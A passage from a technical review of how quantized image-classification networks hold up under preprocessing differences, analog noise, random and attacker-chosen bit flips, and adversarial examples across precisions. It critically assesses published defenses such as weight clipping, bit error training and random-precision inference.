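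The advantage is larger in ResNet50. Quantizing it to 4 bits with PACT raises its score under all adversarial attacks combined from 3.01% at full precision to 13.71%, but slightly lowers its score on corrupted images, from 40.37% to 38.53%. The two kinds of robustness are not always opposed, however. At 4 bits, ResNet50 scores highest of the architectures on both tests, although Xiao and colleagues report that the architectures rank in opposite orders on the two.

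### Decoders and resizing

The software that prepares an image can also change it. A phone may decode or resize a JPEG with a different library from the one used in training. Xiao and colleagues tested three decoders and eleven resizing methods and measured the standard deviation of accuracy across the 14 settings. For ResNet18, the standard deviation was 0.53 points at full precision and 1.82 with LSQ at 8 bits.

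The choice of decoder made almost no difference. Nearest-neighbor resizing, which copies the closest pixel instead of blending several, reduced accuracy the most. The full-precision ResNet18 lost 1.9 points, the 8-bit LSQ version lost 5.2 and the 2-bit version lost 6.5.

Xiao and colleagues conclude that quantized networks are sensitive to these differences, but rounding is probably not the main cause. The standard deviation more than triples between full precision and 8 bits, then barely rises, to 1.90 at 4 bits and 2.05 at 2 bits. If rounding were responsible, the effect should be small at 8 bits and much larger at 2, where the same range has steps 85 times as wide. All the quantized networks had extra training that the full-precision original did not, which may have made them dependent on one way of resizing images. A 32-bit network with the same extra training would settle the question,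 but the benchmark does not include one. For the same reason, rounding may not be the cause of the one-point loss on corrupted images at 8 bits. Xiao and colleagues' advice to process images the same way during training and deployment is sound whatever the cause.

### Noisy computations

Analog chips represent a network's numbers as physical quantities such as voltages or light, and they can multiply and add far more efficiently than digital chips, but with some noise. Wang, Borras and colleagues (2025), in *On Hardening DNNs against Noisy Computations*, simulated this on CIFAR-10 by adding random noise to every activation after each layer:

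a′ = a + n, where n is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ

All layers have the same σ. To summarize how much noise a network tolerates, Wang and colleagues fit a curve to its accuracy at different noise levels:

accuracy(σ) = a_min + (a_max − a_min) / (1 + e^((σ − μ)/w))

Here a_max is the highest accuracy, a_min is the lowest (normally that of random guessing), and w sets how gradually accuracy falls. When σ equals μ, called the midpoint noise level, the exponential equals 1 and accuracy is halfway between a_max and a_min. For a ten-class network whose accuracy falls from 75% to the 10% expected from guessing, μ is the noise level at which accuracy is 42.5%. The midpoint does not measure accuracy at low noise, so it has to be read together with a_max.

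Wang and colleagues trained networks with quantized weights and activations without noise, then added noise at inference. They used either separate step sizes for different activations or one step size for all of them.

| Network | Precision | Activation step | Peak accuracy (%) | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | Full | None | 87.7 | 0.154 |
| VGG-11 | 8 bits | Separate | 87.2 | 0.024 |
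| VGG-11 | 8 bits | 2 | 76.8 | 0.222 |
| VGG-11 | 4 bits | Separate | 86.5 | 0.031 |
| VGG-11 | 4 bits | 2 | 78.3 | 0.230 |
| ResNet-18 | Full | None | 87.0 | 0.495 |
| ResNet-18 | 8 bits | Separate | 87.3 | 0.452 |
| ResNet-18 | 8 bits | 8 | 85.7 | 0.625 |
| ResNet-18 | 4 bits | Separate | 86.8 | 0.281 |
| ResNet-18 | 4 bits | 8 | 86.5 | 0.665 |

Quantization lowers the noise tolerance of these networks when the step sizes are separate and raises it when the step size is constant and large. The choice of step size matters more than the number of bits. At 4 bits, it changes the midpoint of ResNet-18 from 0.281 to 0.665. However, too large a step reduces a network to random guessing, which happens at a step of 3 for VGG-11 and 10 for ResNet-18.

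Wang and colleagues leave the reason for a later study, but a likely one is that the noise stays the same size while the activations grow. With a step of 8, any activation below 4 rounds to zero, so training has to produce larger activations, which makes the noise relatively smaller. If this is right, the gain comes from a stronger signal, and a chip with a limited voltage range may not provide it. Larger activations would also give no protection against an attacker who changes the input, because the network would enlarge the adversarial perturbation along with them.

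In LeNet-5, a much smaller network, the 8-bit version had higher peak accuracy and tolerated more noise than the 4-bit version. With a constant step size, extra bits widen the range without making the grid finer, so 8 bits cover a range 16 times as wide as 4 bits do. Wang and colleagues suggest that the 8-bit network therefore loses less to clipping. In ResNet-18, however, the 4-bit version has the higher midpoint at every constant step size of 1 or more at which the network still works.

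Wang and colleagues attribute VGG-11's low noise tolerance to error amplification, the effect Lin and colleagues described. Depth alone cannot explain the low tolerance, because ResNet-18 tolerates about three times as much noise at full precision, even though noise enters it at 33 points and VGG-11 at 27. Wang and colleagues think ResNet-18's shortcut connections help by carrying information past several noisy layers.

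### Training with noise

Adding noise during training improves noise tolerance far more than quantization does. Wang and colleagues trained full-precision networks with the same amount of noise they later used in testing. This raised the midpoint from 0.286 to 2.59 for LeNet-5, from 0.154 to 2.957 for VGG-11 and from 0.494 to 3.023 for ResNet-18. Quantized networks trained this way had almost the same accuracy curves as the full-precision ones, so quantization barely changed noise tolerance, which is useful for anyone who needs a smaller network.

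Wang and colleagues trained a separate network for each noise level they tested, with matching noise in training, so these midpoints describe a series of networks. A single LeNet-5 on a real chip would have to work at noise levels it was not trained on. In *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis from the same group at Heidelberg, Klein (2025) reports that noisy training is the most effective method only when the noise in training matches the noise in use. This match is hard to guarantee because analog chips differ from one another and drift with temperature. Klein proposes variance-aware noisy training, which varies the scale of the noise during training so that accuracy stays stable when conditions change.

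### What a flipped bit does

A single flipped bit in a stored weight can change it by half its range, much more than the slight random noise that Fang and colleagues added to each weight of code models. Flipping bit j of an integer weight, counting from 0, changes it by 2^j steps, so flipping the highest bit of an 8-bit weight changes it by 128 of its 256 levels.

If every bit flips independently with probability p, a network with W weights of b bits has p · b · W flips on average. For 5 million 8-bit weights and an error rate of 0.1%, that is 0.001 × 8 × 5,000,000 = 40,000 flips, of which 5,000 are in a weight's highest bit. Those 5,000 flips cause most of the damage, because the squared changes from flipping each of the eight bits are 1, 4, 16 and so on up to 16,384, and the highest bit accounts for 75% of their sum.

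Using fewer bits barely changes the average error that random bit flips cause in a weight, because there are fewer flips but each is larger on average. Flipping one bit of a b-bit weight changes it by 1, 2, 4, … or 2^(b−1) steps, depending on the bit. These changes add up to 2^b − 1 steps, which is the full width of the range. If each bit flips with probability p, the expected change per weight is therefore about p times that width, whether the weight has 4 bits or 8.

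Engineers may accept such errors to save energy. Lowering the voltage of a chip's memory reduces its power consumption, but the bit error rate rises exponentially. *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators* (Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues, 2020) cites measurements in which a network that can tolerate a 1% bit error rate allows memory energy savings of about 30%. Common error-correcting codes cannot repair two errors in the same 64-bit word, and at a 1% error rate, 13.5% of words have two or more.

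Bit errors are also far larger than rounding errors. *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness*, a 2021 follow-up by Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues, compares the two on an 8-bit network using signal-to-noise ratios. The ratio is 33.6 decibels for rounding, so the weights have about 2,300 times the power of the rounding errors. With 1% bit errors, it is −0.65 decibels, so the errors have slightly more power than the weights.

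### Robust quantization

Stutz and colleagues protect the weights in three stages, starting with the quantizer. They tested several 8-bit quantizers on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 5.5 million weights. The table shows the percentage of test images that the classifier got wrong. Each row after the second adds one change to the row above.

| Quantizer | No bit errors | 0.05% bit errors | 0.5% bit errors |
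|---|---|---|---|
| One range for the whole network | 4.63 | 86.01 | 90.71 |
| One range per layer | 4.36 | 5.51 | 24.76 |
| Range fitted to the smallest and largest weights | 4.36 | 6.47 | 40.78 |
| Unsigned integers | 4.42 | 6.97 | 17.00 |
| Rounding to the nearest level | 4.32 | 5.10 | 11.28 |

All five quantizers perform about equally well without bit errors, so clean accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer one. When all layers share a single quantization range, the layer with the largest weights determines how much a bit flip can change a weight in any layer. In layers with small weights, that change is very large relative to the weights. Giving each layer its own range largely fixes this at the lower error rate.

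Fitting each range more tightly makes a flipped bit change the weight by less, but it increases the error. Using unsigned integers then reduces the error. Stutz and colleagues attribute this to the highest bit of a signed integer, which marks the integer's sign but no longer matches the weight's sign when the range is off-center. This explanation seems incomplete, because flipping the highest bit moves the weight by 128 levels in either format. The last change replaces truncation, which always rounds down, with ordinary rounding. Training can compensate for truncation as long as the stored weights are intact, but not once bits flip. At 4 bits and a 0.5% bit error rate, with the clipping described next, ordinary rounding reduces the test error from 90.36% to 7.71%.

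### Weight clipping

The second stage limits every weight to the range from −w_max to w_max during training. Making all weights smaller does not by itself improve robustness, because dividing them by ten also divides the error from each bit flip by ten and usually leaves the network's decisions unchanged.

Clipping works together with the cross-entropy loss, which is lower when the gaps between the logits are large. A network with small weights can produce a large gap only by adding up many contributions, so training spreads the work over more weights, and a bit flip in any one matters less. At a bit error rate of 1%, the test error falls from 32.05% without clipping to 13.08% with w_max = 0.15, 8.93% with 0.1 and 7.18% with 0.05. Clean error rises from 4.32% without clipping to 5.44% with w_max = 0.05. At 0.025, the network can no longer produce confident predictions, and the error rises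 both with and without bit flips.

To check this explanation, Stutz and colleagues trained the networks to assign only 90% probability to the correct class, which reduces the need for large logit gaps. With w_max = 0.15, the error under 1% bit errors rose from 13.08% to 29.40%, as they predicted. With w_max = 0.05, it rose only from 7.18% to 7.30%, perhaps because a network with weights that small needs many of them to contribute even to reach 90%.

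### Random bit error training

The third stage exposes the network to flipped bits during training. Each step of random bit error training works as follows:

1. Clip the full-precision master weights and quantize them.
2. Compute the loss and its gradient with the intact quantized weights.
3. Flip each stored bit with probability p, and compute the loss and gradient again with the damaged weights.
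4. Add the two gradients and use the sum to update the master weights.

The first gradient preserves accuracy when the weights are intact. Flips begin only after the loss falls below 1.75, because starting earlier can prevent the network from learning. Random-precision training also perturbs the weights at each step, but only through rounding.

In the 2021 paper, Stutz and colleagues also gave each layer its own clipping limit. The table shows test error in percent at several bit error rates. The number after "clipping" is w_max, and training used p = 1%.

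| Method | Precision | No bit errors | 0.5% | 1% | 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust quantization only | 8 bits | 4.32 | 11.28 | 32.05 | 68.65 |
| Clipping, 0.1 | 8 bits | 4.82 | 6.95 | 8.93 | 12.22 |
| Clipping, 0.1, and bit error training | 8 bits | 4.90 | 6.36 | 7.41 | 8.65 |
| Clipping by layer, 0.25 | 8 bits | 4.96 | 6.21 | 7.04 | 8.14 |
| Clipping by layer, 0.25, and bit error training | 8 bits | 4.62 | 5.62 | 6.36 | 7.02 |
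| Clipping by layer, 0.25, and bit error training | 4 bits | 4.83 | 5.95 | 6.65 | 7.48 |

Most of the improvement comes from clipping, which also takes the least computation. Bit error training matters more as the error rate rises. With all three measures, going from 8 bits to 4 lowers accuracy by less than half a point at every error rate in the table, which agrees with the calculation that fewer bits barely change the average damage. Stutz and colleagues estimate that this approach saves 20% of the energy at 8 bits and lowers accuracy by at most 0.8 points, or saves 30% at 4 bits and lowers it by at most 2 points.

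The flips have to be random in training too. Earlier methods measured which memory cells fail on a particular chip and trained the network on that fixed pattern. When Stutz and colleagues trained a network on a simulated pattern that flipped 2.5% of bits, it misclassified 7.87% of images with that pattern. When only 1% of bits were flipped, all of them among those flipped in training, the error rose to 14.14%. A second network, trained on a fixed pattern with clipping, had 7.41% error on that pattern and 61.59% on random ones.

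Networks trained with random bit flips performed well on bit errors measured on two chips. On the harder chip, where the errors line up in columns, the best network had 7.34% test error at a bit error rate of about 1.08%.

### From one source of noise to another

Memory also briefly holds the input image and the activations, so their bits can flip too. Stutz and colleagues tested bit flips in weights, inputs and activations on the same CIFAR-10 networks, which use 8 bits for all three and clipping by layer. The table again shows test error in percent.

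| Bit errors during training | No bit errors | 1% in weights | 0.5% in inputs | 0.5% in activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.96 | 7.04 | 22.80 | 21.58 |
| Weights | 4.62 | 6.36 | 22.40 | 19.83 |
| Weights and inputs | 5.50 | 7.49 | 9.10 | 25.83 |
| Activations | 5.43 | 7.96 | 21.90 | 10.16 |
| Weights, inputs and activations | 9.16 | 11.09 | 13.80 | 13.51 |

Training with errors in the weights barely protects the network against errors in the inputs, lowering its error rate only from 22.80% to 22.40%. Adding input errors to the training provides that protection but makes the network worse at handling errors in activations. Training with all three kinds of error gives moderate protection against each, but nearly doubles the error rate of intact networks.

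Random bit flips also change an input very differently from the attacks above. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values of 8 bits each, so a 0.5% error rate flips about 123 bits per image. About 15 of these are highest bits, each of which changes a value by 128 brightness levels, or 16 times the usual limit for an adversarial perturbation. Goodfellow and colleagues found on MNIST that training on random pixel noise barely reduced the error under FGSM, which suggests that training on random flips would not stop an adversarial attack either.

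### Bit flips chosen by an attacker

An attacker who can choose which bits to flip needs to flip very few. One technique, Rowhammer, flips bits in memory by repeatedly accessing nearby rows. Stutz and colleagues assume the attacker knows the weights, gradients and quantizer, and can flip up to a fixed number of bits in the weights, at most one per weight.

The attack is a version of PGD that changes the weights instead of the image. It raises the loss on a batch of images by moving a full-precision copy of the weights along the gradient, then quantizes the result. To stay within the limit, it keeps only the largest weight changes, and for each of those weights it changes only the highest bit that differs. It then repeats from the new weights.

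Without defenses against targeted bit-flip attacks, 320 flips can push the test error above 90%, no better than random guessing. In a network with 5.5 million 8-bit weights, that is fewer than one bit in 100,000. A random error rate of 0.05% flips about 22,000 bits in a network of this size, but with robust quantization the test error rises only from 4.32% to 5.10%.

Adversarial bit error training trains the network on bit flips chosen by the attack instead of random ones, and reduces the error under 320 chosen flips to 26.22%. This is the highest error across 80 restarts of the attack, and a stronger attack could raise it. An earlier defense that binarized the weights failed against attacks that targeted a particular wrong class.

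Weight clipping and random bit error training also gave strong protection against bit flips chosen by an attacker, which surprised Stutz and colleagues. A network that relies on many weights has fewer individual weights whose corruption would make it fail, so in this case some robustness to random noise carries over to an attack on the same weights.

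## Whether an attack made at one precision works at another

Drawing the precision at random protects a network only if a perturbation that fools it at one precision often fails at the others. Otherwise, the attacker would not need to know which precision the device had drawn. *Double-Win Quant* (2021) reports that attacks transfer poorly between precisions of the same adversarially trained network, and Fu and colleagues base random precision on the same observation.

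### The transfer matrix

A transfer matrix has a row for each precision at which the attacker generates adversarial examples and a column for each precision at which the network classifies them. Each cell gives the robust accuracy for that pair. The two precisions match on the diagonal, so those cells are ordinary white-box results.

Suppose a network can run at three precisions, and its accuracy under attack is 40% when the attack was made at the precision in use and 60% otherwise. If the defender picks a precision uniformly at random, an attack made at any one precision matches it a third of the time, so average accuracy is (40 + 60 + 60)/3 = 53.3%. With n precisions the average is 60 − 20/n, which rises with n but stays below 60%. In real measurements, the average differs from one attack precision to another, and the attacker would choose the one that gives the lowest.

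Fu and colleagues measured the accuracy of PreActResNet-18, a variant of ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 for each pairing of attack precision and inference precision. They trained one network against 7-step PGD and another with FGSM-RS, a one-step method that begins at a random point. They attacked both networks with PGD-20, and the PGD-trained network also with a Carlini-Wagner variant. In all three tests, accuracy was lower when the two precisions matched, especially at low precision, than when they differed, however far apart they were.

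The average accuracy over all precisions also exceeded that of full-precision networks with the same adversarial training. However, Fu and colleagues give two different full-precision baselines for FGSM-RS, 47.1% beside the matrices and 41.76% in their results table. Averaging over the whole matrix amounts to assuming that the attacker also picks a precision at random. Fu and colleagues make this assumption in their main experiments "for simplicity", but acknowledge that an attacker could favor the precisions that work best.

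### How rounding could hide a perturbation

Fu and colleagues hypothesize that the difference in rounding between two precisions protects the network from the perturbation. Bernhard and colleagues had proposed a similar explanation, quantization shift, in which rounding maps the clean and perturbed values to the same level. They illustrated it with a toy example but did not measure how often it happens.

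A change that an attack causes at one precision can disappear at another because the rounding differs. On grids from 0 to 1, an attack on a 3-bit network might raise an activation from 0.34 to 0.38, which moves its rounded value from 2/7 to 3/7. At 2 bits, both values round to 1/3, so the change disappears. The reverse can also happen. A rise from 0.15 to 0.18 moves the 2-bit value from 0 to 1/3, but at 3 bits both round to 1/7.

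Other changes survive rounding at every precision. These grids all have an odd number of steps, so 1/2 is always a rounding threshold. A rise from 0.48 to 0.53 increases the rounded value from 1/3 to 2/3 at 2 bits, from 3/7 to 4/7 at 3 bits, and from 122/255 to 135/255 at 8 bits. An attacker who looks only at the 3-bit grid has no reason to prefer this activation to the one at 0.34, since both gain one step, but an attacker who also looks at the 2-bit grid does.

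Separate normalization statistics for each precision seem a more likely cause of poor transfer than rounding. Fu and colleagues found that random-precision training, which gives each precision its own statistics, widened the gaps between precisions most at the higher precisions. If rounding were the main cause, adversarial examples should transfer almost perfectly between high precisions, because 8-bit rounding moves a value by at most 0.2% of the range.

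Adversarial examples may also fail to transfer because they barely cross the decision boundary. PGD can push an input far past an ordinary network's boundary, but often only just past an adversarially trained network's, so a slight difference in the logits could restore the correct class. This is a conjecture, but it would explain why Boundary Attack examples transferred far worse than Carlini-Wagner ones on the 8-bit microcontroller networks described earlier. The Boundary Attack shrinks each perturbation until it barely causes a misclassification, so a small change in the network can restore the correct class. Costa and Pinto attribute poor transfer to quantization shift and to differences between the gradients, but the Boundary Attack uses no gradients.

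### Separately trained networks

Bernhard and colleagues trained a separate network for each precision, so their networks differ in more than rounding. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in percent under BIM (iterated FGSM) at a budget of about 8 brightness levels. The columns are the target networks, whose weights and activations are both quantized.

| Source of the examples | Full precision | 1 bit | 2 bits | 3 bits | 4 bits |
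|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 89 | 79 | 87 | 88 | 88 |
| The target itself | 7 | 66 | 6 | 11 | 6 |
| Full-precision network | 7 | 64 | 32 | 38 | 26 |
| Network with 1-bit weights and activations | 88 | 66 | 86 | 79 | 86 |
| Network with 1-bit weights only | 20 | 64 | 27 | 37 | 23 |

Adversarial examples made on the full-precision network leave the 2- to 4-bit networks with 26% to 38% accuracy, well above the 6% to 11% under direct attack. Rounding the activations explains little of this gap. When Bernhard and colleagues quantized only the target's weights, accuracy on the same examples was 33% at 2 bits, 29% at 3 and 27% at 4. Separate training alone can produce such a gap, as it did between Mądry and colleagues' two independently trained copies of one unquantized network.

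BIM examples made on the fully binarized network barely affect the other networks, but they barely affect the binarized network either, because of gradient masking. SPSA is a fairer test because its examples fool the binarized network on most images. The full-precision network was still 81% accurate on those examples, so SPSA attacks transfer poorly from 1 bit.

Bernhard and colleagues checked whether a single FGSM example fools several networks at once, which separate accuracy figures can't show. Of the examples that fooled the full-precision CIFAR-10 network, 31% also fooled all four quantized networks. That is about 27% of the test images, whereas all five networks misclassify only about 4% without an attack. FGSM found these examples with one step on one network, so perturbations that work at every precision cannot be very rare here.

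### Gradients that point in different directions

Bernhard and colleagues' other explanation is gradient misalignment: the direction that raises the loss at one precision may not raise it at another. They measured this with the cosine similarity of the two input gradients a and b,

cos(a, b) = a · b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

which is 1 for gradients in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. Between their separately trained networks it was close to 0, and closest when one of them was fully binarized. Low similarity is therefore a measured fact for these networks. That it causes the poor transfer is an inference.

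A cosine near zero between two networks' gradients doesn't rule out a transferred attack. To first order, a step along one network's gradient raises the other's loss by the cosine times the largest increase that any step of the same L2 length could produce. A random direction in n dimensions typically has a cosine of about 1/√n with the gradient, or 0.018 for a CIFAR-10 image. At a cosine of 0.1, a transferred step is therefore a tenth as effective as the best step but still about 5.5 times as effective as typical random noise, and an iterated attack takes many such steps.

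### Quantization Aware Attack

In *Quantization Aware Attack*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested transfer between ordinary ImageNet networks at a budget of 16 brightness levels. They used a version of iterated FGSM with momentum, which accumulates the gradient over successive steps. The table gives the attack's success rate in percent against ResNet-34 at six precisions, with one column for each network used to make the examples.

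| Precision of the target | ResNet-34, 32 bits | ResNet-34, 2 bits | ResNet-18, 32 bits | ResNet-18, 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 100.0 | 87.3 | 83.3 | 80.8 |
| 8 bits | 99.2 | 89.0 | 82.1 | 81.0 |
| 5 bits | 78.8 | 98.1 | 76.8 | 79.5 |
| 4 bits | 79.6 | 99.0 | 78.0 | 82.8 |
| 3 bits | 79.6 | 100.0 | 76.8 | 84.8 |
| 2 bits | 76.7 | 100.0 | 78.2 | 89.2 |
| Average | 85.7 | 95.6 | 79.2 | 83.0 |

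If this ResNet-34 ran at one of the six precisions chosen at random, the adversarial examples made at 2 bits would still succeed 95.6% of the time. Yang and colleagues say that quantization hinders transfer within one architecture and helps it between architectures, but in both cases the 2-bit source has the higher average success rate.

The pattern is also evidence against rounding as the main cause. The success rate of attacks made on the 32-bit ResNet-34 falls by 20 percentage points as the target network's precision drops from 8 to 5 bits. It falls by only 2 more points from 5 to 2 bits, although the quantization steps become about ten times as wide. The networks at 5 bits and below may have more of their training in common.

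These networks had no adversarial training, and the perturbation budget was twice the usual one for CIFAR-10, so the results do not contradict Fu and colleagues' matrices. But the results show that quantization does not always make attacks transfer poorly between precisions.

Yang and colleagues then built a substitute network to make attacks transfer better. Its weights stay at 2 bits, while its activations alternate between 2-bit and full precision, both during one epoch of fine-tuning and from step to step during the attack, so an adversarial example has to work with both. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 8, they used a ResNet-20 substitute to attack quantized ResNet-20 targets. Compared with plain PGD, this raised the success rate from 74.75% to 92.57% against the 8-bit target and from 62.48% to 90.34% against the 2-bit target. Both attacks had the same targets and budget, so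 in many of the cases where plain PGD failed, a successful perturbation did exist.

Yang and colleagues found that the method raised the momentum attack's average success rate against nine quantized ImageNet networks from 81.9% to 93.7% with a ResNet-34 substitute. They tested adversarially trained targets only at full precision. The average success rate against those targets rose from 23.3% to 34.6%, so most examples still failed.

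Yang and colleagues' explanations are less convincing than their results. The substitute's average gradient similarity to 16 targets rose only from 0.1180 at 32 bits to 0.1250 with the new method, a small change compared with the gain in success against ordinary full-precision networks, from 58.2% to 79.1%. They also argue that low-precision substitutes have a smoother loss, so examples made on them depend less on the details of one network. By their measure, sharpness around the examples fell from 71.8 for the 32-bit ResNet-34 to 25.6 for the ordinary 2-bit version, but was 27.5 for the new substitute. Smoothness could therefore explain why the ordinary 2-bit substitute works better than the 32-bit one, but not why the new substitute works better still.

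They tested for quantization shift by measuring how far the adversarial examples moved the target's activations, relative to the size of the clean activations. Examples from a 32-bit substitute moved them much less than a white-box attack did. Examples from the new method fell between the two. However, an attack that transfers poorly for any other reason would also move the activations less. Running the same examples on the target with activation rounding switched off would distinguish quantization shift from these other causes.

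### Patches across bit-widths

Adversarial patches are stronger evidence that a shared weakness can survive rounding. The attack rules are different, though, because a patch can change its pixels by any amount, and rounding is unlikely to erase it. In *TriQDef*, Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique (2026) made patches of 6 × 6 pixels, 3.5% of a CIFAR-10 image, on full-precision networks and applied them to versions that had gone through quantization-aware training. The table gives success rates in percent for two methods of making patches, LAVAN and GAP.

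| Network | Patch | 32 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56 | LAVAN | 86.43 | 83.24 | 76.22 | 73.08 |
| ResNet-56 | GAP | 84.40 | 56.69 | 54.22 | 47.91 |
| VGG-19 | LAVAN | 88.95 | 85.56 | 79.81 | 77.19 |
| VGG-19 | GAP | 95.79 | 59.65 | 48.70 | 40.69 |

The same three researchers had already reported these experiments in March 2025, in *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses*, so the two papers are not independent evidence. The earlier paper's headline figure of more than 70% at 2 bits holds for LAVAN on CIFAR-10. At the same precision, GAP reached only 41% to 50% on CIFAR-10, and LAVAN reached only 50% to 66% on ImageNet, down from at least 96% at full precision.

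For GAP on ResNet-56, the attack's success rate falls by 36 points between 32 and 2 bits, and 28 of those points are already lost at 8 bits, where rounding is very fine. Changing the architecture did not always reduce success. A LAVAN patch made on ResNet-20 fooled the 2-bit ResNet-56 75.21% of the time, slightly more often than a patch made on the full-precision ResNet-56.

Guesmi and colleagues also found a counterexample to the gradient explanation. The cosine similarity between the gradients of their full-precision and quantized networks was only 0.05 to 0.06, yet many patches transferred. They argue that the gradients share edges and textures that cosine similarity doesn't capture. Their texture measure gives a similarity of 0.80 to 0.82 for every pair of precisions, while the cosine varies from 0.05 to 0.25. A score that hardly varies cannot explain why some pairs transfer better than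 others, and the score may also be high for unrelated gradients.

### Perturbations that an ordinary attack misses

High accuracy off the diagonal means the particular examples an attack produced failed at another precision. For each image, many perturbations within the budget may fool the 4-bit network, and PGD returns one of them. Its loss includes only the 4-bit network, so it does not favor perturbations that also work at 8 bits.

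Suppose that for every image, a tenth of the perturbations PGD might return at 4 bits also fool the 8-bit version. Then 90% of the examples fail to transfer, even though every image has a perturbation that works at both precisions. An attacker who knows the weights could run PGD from 20 random starting points and test each result at both precisions. If the attempts were independent, at least one would work at both for 88% of the images (1 − 0.9^20). Running PGD on a loss that includes every precision should be more efficient still.

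If no shared perturbation existed, the same search would fail no matter how often the attacker repeated it. The transfer matrix would look the same whether or not a shared perturbation existed, so it cannot show that random precision is secure against an attacker who knows the list of precisions.

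## Training and running a network at random precision

*Double-Win Quant* and *2-in-1 Accelerator* use random precision as a defense, because attacks made at one precision transfer poorly to another. The device stores one set of weights and picks a random bit-width for each prediction. Training also picks a random bit-width at each step, so that the same weights work at every bit-width.

Yonggan Fu, Qixuan Yu and Yingyan Lin worked on both papers, and the method is essentially the same in each, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation. *Double-Win Quant* appeared at a machine learning conference and calls the method's two halves random precision training and random precision inference. The other paper appeared at a computer architecture conference, calls the combination Random Precision Switch, and adds a chip design to run it.

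### The algorithm

The designer first chooses a set of precisions, by default 4 to 16 bits, and gives the network separate normalization statistics for each one. When Fu and colleagues combine the method with PGD adversarial training, each training step runs as follows:

1. Draw a bit-width q at random from the set.
2. Round the shared weights θ and the activations to q bits, which gives the network f_q.
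3. Run 7-step PGD on f_q to find a perturbation δ that raises its loss.

4. Update the shared weights, where η is the learning rate:

   θ ← θ − η · ∇_θ L(f_q(x + δ), y)

The attack and the weight update use the same q. If q is 5, the network runs at 5 bits and learns to resist examples made at 5 bits. It never trains at 9 bits on an example made at 5, so the loss does not measure resistance to attacks made at another precision.

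At inference, the device draws q again for each input, rounds the weights and activations to q bits, and predicts the class. In the published pseudocode, the attacker finishes every adversarial image before the device draws q.

Nine of these 13 precisions (every whole number from 4 to 16) have 8 bits or more, where rounding hardly changes a value, so the precisions vary less in effect than their number suggests. The mean square rounding error is proportional to the square of the step size, so the 4-bit draws contribute about 76% of the total squared error and the 5-bit draws another 18%. An attacker who assumes a high precision is nearly right about the rounding 69% of the time.

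### Shared weights and separate normalization

Networks that can switch precision were first developed to save resources. In *Any-Precision Deep Neural Networks*, the device keeps pre-trained full-precision weights and rounds them, along with the activations, to a chosen number of bits at run time. Huang, Liu and colleagues explain in *Double Rounding* that different hardware needs different bit-widths, and that training and storing a separate network for each one takes a lot of compute and memory.

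Rounding the same weights to different precisions causes a problem in batch normalization, a layer that rescales each channel of activations:

a′ = γ · (a − μ) / √(σ² + c) + β

Training records the channel's mean μ and variance σ² and learns γ and β. The small constant c prevents division by zero. The mean and variance depend on the precision. For example, an activation of 0.03 rounds to 0 at 4 bits but to 1/31, or about 0.032, at 5 bits. A channel full of such values has a mean of 0 at 4 bits and about 0.032 at 5 bits, so the average of the two means is wrong at both precisions.

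Switchable batch normalization keeps separate statistics for each precision. Fu and colleagues took it from *Switchable Precision Neural Networks* (Guerra, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) and *AdaBits* (Jin, Yang and Liao, 2020). It needs little extra storage. PreActResNet-18 has about 11 million weights and roughly 4,000 normalized channels, so 13 complete sets of μ, σ², γ and β add up to about 2% of the number of weights. The chip needs no extra circuits, because it can merge the normalization's multiplication into the quantizer's step size and its addition into the layer's bias.

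In earlier networks, separate normalization for each precision kept accuracy high at all of them. Fu and colleagues also intend it to make the network's versions less alike, so they compute each set of normalization statistics from adversarial examples made at that precision.

### The reported gains

Fu and colleagues compared random-precision networks with full-precision networks given the same kind of adversarial training. They assumed the attacker also draws a precision at random from the same set. The table gives accuracy in percent. The attack is PGD-20 with a budget of 8 brightness levels, except on ImageNet, where it is PGD-10 with a budget of 4. FGSM-RS training is the one-step method with a random start, and "Free" training saves compute by using each gradient calculation to update both the image and the weights.

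| Dataset | Network | Training | Clean, full precision | Clean, random | PGD, full precision | PGD, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PreActResNet-18 | PGD-7 | 82.02 | 82.16 | 51.17 | 65.15 |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-32 | PGD-7 | 85.25 | 81.52 | 54.61 | 66.75 |
| CIFAR-10 | PreActResNet-18 | FGSM-RS | 86.08 | 82.11 | 41.76 | 59.33 |
| CIFAR-100 | PreActResNet-18 | PGD-7 | 56.31 | 56.20 | 27.97 | 41.74 |
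| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-32 | PGD-7 | 60.36 | 58.41 | 31.06 | 40.45 |
| SVHN | PreActResNet-18 | PGD-7 | 86.81 | 87.22 | 51.53 | 61.84 |
| SVHN | WideResNet-32 | PGD-7 | 91.07 | 91.05 | 54.39 | 65.59 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | FGSM-RS | 55.45 | 63.21 | 30.28 | 37.93 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | Free | 60.21 | 64.58 | 32.77 | 42.88 |

The gain under PGD ranges from 8 to 18 points across the rows. On CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 gains 14 points with no loss on clean images, while WideResNet-32 gains 12 points but loses 3.7 on clean images.

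The ImageNet rows are odd because random precision also raises clean accuracy, by 7.8 points with FGSM-RS training. Fu and colleagues call this a "triple-win" for clean accuracy, robust accuracy and efficiency. Rounding rarely improves accuracy by that much, so the two training runs may have differed in some other way, or the varied rounding may have reduced overfitting.

In the draft they submitted to the conference, Fu and colleagues also report results for larger perturbation budgets. PreActResNet-18 gained 18.9 points at a budget of 12 and 23.3 at a budget of 16, where its accuracy was 50.54%, compared with 27.28% at full precision. They take the growing advantage as a sign that the method suits more hostile environments. A defense whose accuracy barely falls as the budget doubles also deserves suspicion, but the full comparison is less clear here because clean accuracy changes too. That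 change suggests that a separate network was trained for each budget.

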